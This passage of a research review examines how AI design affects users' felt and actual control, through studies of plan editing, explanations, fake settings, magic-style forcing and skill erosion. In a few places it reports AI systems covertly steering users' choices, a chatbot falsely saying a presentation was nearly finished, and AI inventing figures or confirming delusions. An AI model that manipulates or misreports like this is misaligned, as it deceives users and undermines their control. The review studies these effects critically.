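However, they worked faster, reported a lower workload and were more satisfied with how they had completed the task than in either of the other conditions. Independent readers also rated these emails more highly than emails people had written alone. So people can be more satisfied with a result while feeling less in control of it, even though success often raises ratings of control.

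Users kept the final say. They could ignore the questions, add their own answers, make other requests and edit the draft, and the reply went out only when they pressed a button. The employee still decided whether to join the committee, but the system worked out which decisions the email required and what the possible answers were. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment by Barlas and Obhi in which people felt more agency when they had more alternatives. A short list of answers may therefore reduce users' sense of agency if they treat it as complete, even when they are free to add to it.

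The study has two weaknesses as a test of framing. First, the questions appeared as soon as the user opened the email, so the system both started the task and framed it. Having users press a button to request the same questions would separate the two. Second, participants rated their agency by whether they felt they had written the reply, and they had typed less of it, so a lower rating may simply have been accurate. This objection applies less to the question about control over the content.

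Professional users can also like an AI's framing but feel less in control when using it. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents an image editor called Atelier. A user might ask for a "more dramatic" picture, which could mean changing the contrast, lighting, colours or only part of the image. Atelier responds with sliders and other controls rather than a finished edit. A model chooses which controls to display, which part of the picture each applies to and its initial setting. The user can then adjust, combine, remove or reuse them.

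Twelve people with intermediate to professional experience of image editing used these AI-selected controls and also set up controls manually in the same program. They strongly preferred the AI's selection and said it supported creative exploration. Although they changed the AI's settings substantially, they reported significantly less control with its selection than with the manual setup. Their answers were more mixed when they compared the two versions directly.

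A possible reason, based on the interviews, is that participants could change every value but often had little idea why the AI had chosen that control or setting. Amin and colleagues conclude that being able to adjust an AI's interpretation does not make the interpretation clear to everyone. Each slider had a predictable effect, but people could not predict which controls and settings the AI would select. In a manual editor, they would have made those choices themselves. Research on interfaces that adapt to the user has long found that showing only the relevant tools also makes it harder to know which tools will appear.

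In both studies, users could change anything the AI had proposed, so they probably rated their control lower because they did less to shape the task, not because they had less power over the result. But a user who never thinks of an option the AI left out has lost some actual control and may not notice. Neither study's ratings of control would detect this loss. A researcher could test for it by leaving an important option off the list and counting how many people add it.

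### Seeing and editing a plan

A system can propose a complete plan and let the user revise it, instead of asking questions first. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a pair of robot arms that handle objects on a table. The user types a request such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box", and a language model turns it into a list of actions, such as picking up a cup and placing it somewhere else. The user can open an action to see its smaller steps, including each position the arm will move to and when the gripper closes.

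The robots first carry out the plan in a simulation that models the objects' physics, so the user can see, for example, whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin would fall in or tumble off the side. She can then rewrite the request, add or reorder actions, or change the details of a step. If an edit makes things worse, she can return to an earlier version. The real arms move only when she tells them to execute the plan.

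Schroder and colleagues tested the interface with 35 people, who each used several versions of it for one task (setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing up). Participants reported more control and found the robot's behaviour more transparent with the full version than with a baseline that neither showed the plan nor let them edit it. The full version added several features to the baseline, including the visible plan, editing tools and step-by-step playback, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of editing.

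This design gives people more actual control as well as a stronger feeling of it, because they can find and correct a mistake before the robot makes it. The extra control depends on how closely the robot follows the plan. The simulated and physical arms use the same motion control, which helps, but the simulation would be misleading if the camera system got an object's position wrong. Users also have to spend time inspecting and correcting the plan, and some could do a small task like clearing a table faster by hand.

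A scheduling agent could show a similar plan, listing each meeting it intends to move and each person it intends to email. The user could then keep the budget review on Tuesday before the agent emailed anyone. But the agent's later steps may depend on people's replies, which it cannot simulate as reliably as a falling bowl. If a client refused the new time, the agent would have to return with a revised plan. Otherwise, the user would have approved only the steps before the refusal.

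### One change at a time or all at once

Someone who uses an agent for months also has to keep its instructions up to date. Some agents read a list of the user's preferences and project rules before acting, and a new entry can contradict an old one. Suppose the scheduling agent's list includes "no calls before nine", and the user adds "take calls from the Sydney office in their afternoon". The agent could rewrite the whole list to fit the new rule, or point out the conflict and let the user decide.

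*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that highlights existing entries that may conflict with a new one and lets the user fix them individually or ask the AI to revise everything. Twelve people used it to update game design documents and lists of an AI agent's memories, and also worked with ChatGPT Canvas, a more automated editor. Half of them first asked the new interface only to flag the conflicts and then dealt with each one separately, although they could have asked the AI to revise everything.

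People seemed more engaged with the new interface than with Canvas but did not report a significantly higher workload. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that the benefits of better control can offset the effort of reviewing changes by hand. They think users may have swapped composing prompts for judging conflicts. But twelve participants are too few to establish that the workload was the same. Only half of them chose to work step by step, and that choice is weak evidence about perceived control because people might make it simply to avoid mistakes.

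Showing users the conflicts before the AI rewrites anything has a clearer advantage for actual control, because resolving one conflict can create another and the user has a chance to notice. A single large revision can be just as reversible if the program keeps the old version, but the user has to find the bad change before she knows to reverse it. Reviewing every change to a list of several hundred rules would be tiresome. A designer could reduce the effort by grouping minor changes and separately showing any that alter what the agent may do without asking.

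### Showing what the system will do, and why

A designer can also have the system display its intentions or reasons, which, unlike the choices so far, leaves the user's part in the task unchanged. In the comparator model, people feel in control when events match their predictions. Someone supervising an autopilot sends no command from which to predict its next turn, but a message announcing the turn lets them predict it.

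In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. People accepted the automated system more readily and performed better when messages showed them what it was about to do. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, which shares an author with the study, the messages also increased people's sense of control.

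This increase may have little to do with being able to intervene. A message announcing the system's next action puts a thought in the operator's mind just before a matching event, which satisfies two of Wegner and Wheatley's three conditions for feeling that one caused it. The message would satisfy them even if it came too late for the operator to object. It adds actual control only if the operator has the time and the means to stop the system.

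In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues gave people an obstacle avoidance task in which they were either free or not free to choose the direction. On some trials, the system displayed its confidence in the direction to take. People felt more agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better when they saw this information. They also felt more agency when the system chose the direction for them.

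That last result conflicts with Berberian's flight simulator experiment, in which people felt less agency when the computer chose the heading. The better performance or the easier decision may explain the difference. The confidence display could help someone who is free to choose decide when to overrule the system, but it doesn't explain why the system favors left over right. It gives no extra control to someone who has to go left anyway.

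*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 driving-simulator study, compared kinds of explanation. People either controlled the car themselves or had an AI assist them, and they felt less in control with the AI. The explanations referred to the immediate goal of a manoeuvre, the longer-term goal behind it, both, or neither. To take an invented example, "changing lanes to pass the lorry" gives an immediate goal, and "keeping to the fastest route" gives a longer-term one. Explanations partly restored the feeling of control, especially when they gave both goals.

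Explanations were less effective when people had declared what they intended and the outcome did not match it. This makes sense, because a driver who wanted to turn left but was taken right can understand the reason for the detour and still know that the car overrode her choice. Declaring an intention also gives people a clear standard for judging the result. Someone who has told an agent only to "clear my week" has no such standard for each meeting, so an explanation might reassure her about a change she would have rejected if she had thought about it beforehand.

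Showing an AI's intentions can make people trust it more without making the team more successful. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) reports three experiments with Overcooked, a video game in which partners prepare as many recipes as possible before time runs out. Half the participants could see what their AI partner intended to do next. In the first experiment, with 60 people, this group trusted the AI more and credited it with a larger contribution, but their teams scored no better. In the second, with 68 people, this group again trusted the AI more and passed more items to it, but their teams did worse. The researchers think the AI probably played too poorly for closer cooperation to help.

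*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) reports that players who saw the AI's intentions were also more willing to delegate control to it. A display meant to preserve users' sense of control can therefore encourage them to give more control to the AI.

The third experiment asked 100 people how much control and responsibility they felt. Players who saw the intentions reported more control after successful games and less when they and the AI had coordinated badly. They also felt more responsible for success in games where only they could reach some of the ingredients. Berberian and colleagues interpret this as a more reliable sense of control. But the players' ratings tracked how well the game went, and a player can fully control her own part and still lose because her partner is slow.

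Detailed reasons can also make people feel that a decision is less their own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, most of them studying business, hypothetical workplace decisions such as whom to hire or which supplier to use. All the students saw the same AI recommendations, but about half saw six to eight points of reasoning with each one, while the others saw only a brief statement. The students then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision". Those who saw the detailed reasons averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the others.

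The difference is small, and it reached significance in only two of the six scenarios when each was tested separately. The students also made no real decision and only predicted how they would feel. Those who scored high on openness to experience, a measure of intellectual curiosity, differed slightly in the opposite direction. Margondai and colleagues suggest that a detailed case is harder to disagree with and gives the impression that the AI has already done the thinking. The result is still a warning for Atelier's designers, because explaining every slider could make users feel that even more of the edit belonged to the AI.

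These findings may be consistent if explanations affect people differently depending on who makes the decision. When a machine is going to act anyway, information about its plans makes events more predictable, and people feel more in control of them. When the decision belongs to the user, a full set of reasons can replace some of the thinking that made the decision feel like her own. A confidence rating leaves most of that thinking to her, which could be why Vantrepotte's participants felt more agency while Margondai's students felt less. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. An experiment could test it by giving people the same explanation for a choice they are about to make and for one the machine has already made.

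The table brings the choices together. The last column assumes that the system works as designed.

| Design choice | Effect on perceived control | Actual control it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a key instead of speaking | Possibly higher, but two small experiments don't settle it | None, if the system recognises speech correctly |
| Letting the user start instead of the system | Probably higher; the direct evidence here is a prediction | Choice of whether and when to begin, but not of what follows |
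| Having the AI ask questions before drafting a reply | Lower than with prompts or no AI | None over the final text; users may overlook options that the AI leaves out |
| Having the AI choose which controls to show | Lower, although people strongly preferred it | Easier access to useful controls; users can still change every setting |
| Letting the user see, test and edit a plan | Higher than with no visible plan | Power to change or reject steps before they happen |
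| Reviewing changes one at a time | Unclear; half the users worked this way by choice | A chance to stop each unwanted change |
| Announcing the system's next action | Higher | None unless the user has time and a way to stop it |
| Displaying the system's confidence | Higher | None in itself; may help a user who is free to choose decide when to overrule it |
| Explaining immediate and long-term goals | Partly restored, but less so when the outcome contradicts a declared intention | None in itself |
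| Giving detailed reasons for a recommendation | Slightly lower in hypothetical decisions | None in itself; may give the user grounds for rejecting it |

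## When people feel in control and are not

Several designs in the table raise users' perceived control without giving them more actual control. Psychologists began to study this mismatch in the 1970s with games of chance, where players have no control over the result.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the odds justify. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident about a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as competition, familiarity or a choice to make. In one study, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous, although the opponent's manner could not affect the result. *Deployment of Personal Luck*, a later work, breaks the illusion into two errors: people think they can influence a chance event, and they think they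 have an ordinary skill for doing so.

In Langer's most influential study, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces. Some buyers chose their ticket and others did not. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who chose were twice as likely to refuse to sell their ticket back. They also wanted more money for it, $8.67 compared with $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

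Someone can be reluctant to sell a lottery ticket without expecting it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that the tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may simply have picked one they liked. They may also have expected to feel worse if they gave up a ticket they had picked and it then won. Another problem is that some people already believe one option is luckier than the rest. If they can choose, they take that option and rate their chances highly because of a belief they held before choosing.

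Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average, and those who did not rated it at 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents. Choice made people more confident when it improved their chances, but rarely otherwise.

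Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. A computer placed a dollar in one of three boxes at random, and participants estimated each box's chance of holding it. About 22% gave the boxes unequal chances, whether they had chosen their own box or received one at random. People who believed in things like horoscopes and lucky numbers were more likely to give unequal estimates. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate Langer's result in four experiments and failed each time.

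The lottery study is therefore poor evidence that choice creates an illusion. But the later experiments mostly measured how likely people thought they were to win, not how much control they felt. An irrelevant choice can increase the feeling of control, as in Chen and Zhang's balloon game, and may do so without making people expect a better result.

### Settings that do nothing

It is harder to tell whether a setting on a social media feed has worked than whether you have won a lottery. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied this through interviews and an online study, using an experimental feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One slider supposedly adjusted the popularity of the posts but actually shuffled them. When the feed did not match what people had asked for, they often took responsibility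 for the mismatch.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put the original effect at about one point on a seven-point satisfaction scale. Their own study, which Vaccaro co-wrote, found a much smaller effect. They analysed data from 762 people, from a random sample of US households, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Participants had either no setting, a working popularity slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale.

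The effect was small partly because fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the fake slider raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and that feeling in control made people a little more satisfied.

The researchers considered four explanations for such an effect. People might see an improvement in the feed because they expect the slider to produce one. They might also enjoy clicking, like having a control available even if they never use it, or prefer a shuffled feed because it is more varied. Only the first explanation had much support. People who ignored the slider felt no more in control than people who had none, and neither the swap button nor shuffling alone raised satisfaction much. The support is indirect, because the researchers chose not to ask about expectations in case asking changed them. People also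 decided for themselves whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not account for.

Most people in this experiment saw posts on topics they had picked from a list, which may have given them little reason to adjust anything. But Hsu and colleagues found the same small effect in follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users who saw their own feeds, and well over half of those with a slider used it. A fake control can probably make some people feel more in control, but it seems to improve their experience less than Vaccaro and colleagues' early result suggested.

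### A small amount of real control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested a control that worked but had narrow limits. The study asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to five dollars. Participants could rely on a statistical model, but they learned that its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

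Dietvorst and colleagues report that only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept all of its predictions or none. That rose to 73% when people could overrule ten of the twenty predictions, and to 76% when they could adjust every prediction by up to ten percentiles. People in these two groups also made more accurate predictions than those who couldn't change the model's predictions, because more of them used the model. Those who could adjust every prediction moved them by an average of only 4.7 percentiles.

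In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want *some* control over the outcome but care less about how much. In a third study, people who could adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

People could have made these choices without an illusion of control, since anyone who expects to spot a few of the model's mistakes should prefer a version she can correct. The experiments also recorded which version people chose, not how much control they felt. This explanation makes it harder to see why people cared so little about the size of the adjustment. Later work by Schaap and colleagues also suggests that a little control does not always decide what people choose, because the benefits on offer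 can matter more to them.

Dietvorst and colleagues present their finding as a way to get people to use good algorithms, but it could work just as well for getting them to use bad ones. If a scheduling agent lets its user shift any meeting by up to fifteen minutes, she might approve a plan that puts a client call on the wrong day.

### Choices that someone else has steered

A magician can let a spectator choose freely and still know which card she will end up with. Magicians call this *forcing*, and Toida describes three ways of doing it.

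One way a magician can influence a spectator's choice is to make one option more likely. In the position force, the magician lays out several cards and puts the desired one where people tend to choose, perhaps because it is the easiest to reach. The spectator could still take any of them. Another way is to make the choice irrelevant. In the criss-cross force, the spectator cuts the deck wherever she likes, but where she cuts has no effect on the card the magician reveals. Many people don't notice this and feel that they controlled the outcome. A third way is to decide afterwards what the choice meant. Suppose there are two cards and the magician wants the spectator to end up with the left one. He asks her to point to a card. If she points to the left one, he hands it to her. If she points to the right one, he takes it away and says that she has eliminated it. In experiments by Pailhès and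 colleagues, participants still reported a sense of choice and freedom when this technique was used on them.

Toida argues that forcing works because much of the spectator's agency is real. The spectator does compare the cards, settle on one and pick it up, which supports her false belief that the result came from her. She keeps decision-level agency, the experience of having made the choice. In a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues, which Toida also cites, some participants did not notice when the researchers presented them with an option they had not picked, and even gave reasons for picking it.

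Many AI systems choose which options a person sees and in what order. An article on AIhub gives the example of a recommender system that selects a few videos from a vast catalogue, and notes that such systems favour some user actions over others. The user still compares the videos and clicks on one. Toida describes a study in a virtual supermarket in which making healthy products more conspicuous changed what people bought but made no clear difference to how they experienced the decision. The study did not measure the sense of agency directly.

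An AI has more ways to steer people in a conversation. Toida reports an experiment by Wen, Cao and colleagues (not the team behind the dot game) in which an AI used techniques from magic while people designed a virtual environment. The AI led the conversation towards a target that the researchers had set in advance, asking questions that narrowed the options and reframing people's answers. Participants still reported relatively high levels of agency. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) examined covert influence on decisions with more at stake, such as purchases and personal conflicts. Its 233 participants had help from either a neutral AI agent or one of two designed to manipulate them, and the study concluded that people's decisions are susceptible to manipulation by AI.

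The comparison with magic has limits. A magician wants the spectator to pick one particular card and hides the method, while a recommender system may rank thousands of videos by what it predicts the user will enjoy, and the user can search for something else. Every list also has to put something first. Toida points out that if any outside influence on a choice removed a person's agency, almost nobody would ever have agency. Whether the user could realistically find and take another option matters more than whether the system influenced the choice. If a scheduling agent offers three times for the budget review, the user does choose one, but she may not wonder why all three are on Friday afternoon.

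### What daily users say they gain

Each experiment above covered a single task. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what people feel when chatbots are part of everyday life. In 2025, the researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos about their experiences, and the researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours.

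People most often described a gain in agency, which they credited to using AI. Beacock and colleagues use "agency" more broadly than most psychologists do, to mean a general feeling of being able to shape one's own life. One man photographed a broken door, learned from ChatGPT what the part was called and fixed the door. A parent in Singapore whose son has autism learned what to ask the clinicians, and said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control."

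These gains often mattered more to people than the system's mistakes. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using AI because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, such as escaping a religious cult. Another chatbot gave a medical student investment advice that included an invented figure. He said the chatbot couldn't break his trust because he had never trusted it.

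When people explained how AI had increased their agency, they relied mostly on intuition. Some thought it freed up time for more meaningful goals, and others said its encouragement made them more confident. Beacock and colleagues suggest this may be a form of empowerment that people feel vividly but that remains "thin at the level of understanding".

A gain can be real even if the explanation for it is thin. The man with the broken door doesn't need to know how a language model interprets a photograph, because he can see that the door works. Other claims are much harder to check. The business owner said that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, which nobody could measure. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be more confidence without any new ability. Several participants also had doubts and worried that they were losing skills.

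The choice of participants also biases the results towards positive reports, because people who found chatbots useless would not have been using them every day. A few participants still reported no gain in agency. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study, and Jigsaw staff led the writing. People with unpredictable lives and little support from others reported the largest gains. They may have had the most to gain, but also the fewest people around them to question what the chatbot told them.

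### Handing over judgement in conversations with Claude

Interviews can show what people believe AI has done for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations instead. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read them.

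Sharma and colleagues define an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, leads her to value judgements that aren't really hers, or leads her to act against her values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what she did next, so they measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation had features that could lead to such a result. The table shows the three kinds of disempowerment potential, with rates for severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had occurred.

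| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could give the user false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
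| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

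An interaction with an AI system can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and could therefore mislead the patient, but most patients benefit from going. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister may get exactly what she wanted to say but couldn't put into words.

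Sharma and colleagues summarise about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the AI had written or coached them through, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once and told the AI things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people may never notice the harm or return to the conversation to mention it. But when an event is this rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the count. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

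The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Where there were signs of actual distortion, ratings were below average if users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly a result of the measure, because regret was one of the signs used to classify these conversations. Ratings stayed above average if users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no sign of doubting them.

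These ratings are limited evidence because they are voluntary, they apply to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how users would have rated a different answer. A thumbs up also shows approval rather than a feeling of control. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, so they were not claiming to be in charge. Others asked for a script because they wanted one. Still, the results suggest that a company cannot rely on users' approval to tell when they are giving up control, especially when they have come to believe something false.

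Approval matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose among Claude's responses, the share of disempowering ones changed little. The preference model therefore did not reward such responses as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

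### Is it ever right to fake control?

Some illusions of control are deliberate. Smithsonian Magazine reports that pedestrian crossing buttons in many places do almost nothing, and that office thermostats may be there mainly to stop complaints. It also relays the argument that such buttons can do people good. Little depends on them, and people lose nothing by pressing them.

There is a more serious argument for illusions of control when people supervise machines. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* says these illusions are common in work with automated systems, and that designers should weigh the ethical problems against benefits such as keeping an operator engaged. Operators who disengage are slow to notice errors and to take over in an emergency. The review cites research in which people paid more attention to events they felt they controlled, and remembered them better. If a false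 feeling of control has the same effects, an operator who overestimates her influence might watch the machine more closely.

But keeping an operator engaged is useful only if she can do something when the machine fails. Suppose the scheduling agent has a stop button that isn't connected to anything. An attentive user sees the agent emailing the wrong client, presses the button and waits. If she had known the button was fake, she could have disconnected her email account instead. The argument is stronger when the operator can take over and is wrong only about how much of the routine work she does, as when a car corrects her steering without her noticing. Even then, engagement may not be enough. The review describes a driving study in which reminders kept people's hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but people still failed to prevent a crash.

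Doctors face a similar question about placebos. The American Medical Association's guidelines forbid placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent, Hsu and colleagues report. The public is more tolerant. In a 2013 survey, 76% of people thought a placebo was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought it never was. Hsu and colleagues consider fake settings on social media harder to justify than placebos, because people use a feed for many different purposes and one deception is unlikely to serve them all. They allow rare exceptions, such as when a user with an eating disorder asks to see more dieting videos. The platform might pretend to comply because she would endorse the deception to protect her health. Yet it could ask her in advance, while she is well, whether she wants that protection.

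A fake control also misleads people about who is responsible. Many participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' study took responsibility when the feed did not do what they expected, even if the setting had been random. People who trust a setting may also stop looking for other protection. Hsu and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a five-billion-dollar settlement followed. According to Toida, people's strong feeling that they chose for themselves does not make an influence legitimate, and may simply mean that the influence is hard to detect.

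Designers may be able to keep much of the benefit without deceiving anyone. Some placebos still help patients who know they are taking a placebo, and people in a replication of the dot game felt more in control with the computer's help even though they knew it was helping. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants accepted the model once they had a little real control and knew the exact limits of that control. A scheduling agent could likewise let the user decide a few things that matter to her, such as which meetings can't be moved, and tell her plainly which decisions it will make without her.

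## How delegation weakens understanding

A user may know which decisions her scheduling agent will make but be unable to explain them or make them well herself. Delegation can weaken her understanding of the *task*, meaning how to rearrange a week of meetings and what makes one arrangement better than another. It can weaken her understanding of the *result*, meaning what the agent changed this time, why, and whether the change was right. It can also leave her with a poor understanding of the *system*, including what the agent can do, how it decides, and where it tends to fail.

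Someone who delegates her scheduling to an AI agent could lose her knowledge of her clients, of how the agent works, or of what it has done, and still keep the other two. After a year of delegating, she may have forgotten which clients dislike early calls but still be able to predict that the agent will favour early slots. A new user may know every client's habits but not how the agent picks times. Either of them could fail to notice that the agent moved the budget review last night.

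In slides about pilots, SA Technologies, the engineer Mica Endsley's company, makes a similar distinction between the problem of keeping track of what an aircraft and its automation are doing and the problem of having a poor mental model of the automation. One of its examples is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have had the aircraft descending at 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot can know what both settings do and still not notice which one is active.

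Understanding of the task is the easiest of the three to test, because a researcher can quiz people without the AI. But their scores may not show whether they know when to distrust the AI.

### Losing practice and feedback

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and take over when something goes wrong. She argued that the knowledge they need for unusual situations "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute, because people understand little of it and soon forget it.

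Physical skills fade too. When changing a setting by hand, experienced operators make few adjustments and bring the plant smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, the expert can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own corrections were clumsy. A weaker grasp of the task therefore also makes a particular result harder to understand.

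Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by earlier studies. In it, Bainbridge warns that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, and that their successors would never have the chance to acquire those skills.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, apply the same distinction between losing a skill and never acquiring it to AI assistants. They describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students who could ask an AI tool to solve the practice problems did better than others during practice but worse on a later test without AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, report that these students did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam.

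Another experiment that Cash and colleagues describe tested factual knowledge. People learned about a topic from either a Google search or an AI, then gave a friend advice without using either. Those who had used the AI gave shorter and less helpful advice. They had also spent less time learning, which may explain part of the difference. Both experiments measured how well people understood the task, not how well they understood the AI.

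People may also delegate more than they realise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would prefer to use AI for 20% of a set of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but the actual rate of use was 38%. People don't need more practice at simple sums, but someone who underestimates how often she delegates will also underestimate how much practice she is missing on harder tasks.

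### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) examined how people lose this practice. In research at Anthropic, they recruited 52 software developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half the developers a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by 2026.

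All participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, with instructions to work as fast as possible. They wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The developers who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and the others about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or roughly 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. It was statistically significant (p = .010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

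The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That fits Bainbridge's point about feedback, because the developers without AI made more errors while working, including errors specific to Trio, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned more this way.

Their recordings of people's screens also showed large differences within the AI group. They sorted 24 people into six patterns of use:

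| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
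| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

When each pattern is weighted by its number of people, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%. Those who used AI to understand the library therefore did about as well as people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good conceptual questions may have been stronger programmers to begin with. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the patterns don't establish what caused the differences in learning.

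The four developers who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code took the longest and scored lowest. They were more active than those who just pasted in a solution, and they saw their code improve as they worked. In the dot-steering experiments, continuous action and visible progress made people feel more in control. If the same is true of programming, these developers may have felt in control while learning very little. Shen and Tamkin asked about enjoyment, difficulty and learning, but not about control, so their study does not show whether this happened.

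Developers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they had in fact learned more. This suggests that people who learn less when they use AI can be at least partly aware of it.

The quiz covered the concepts behind Trio, so it measured understanding of the task. It did not test whether people could explain the program they had submitted or knew what kinds of mistake the assistant made. People also took it a few minutes after programming, so it can't show how much they would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents that need fewer instructions, but they expect a larger loss of understanding with them, because some developers thought hard about the problem while composing a question.

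### Endoscopists working without AI again

The best-known evidence that AI can erode experienced workers' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI tools can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

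*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool and in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

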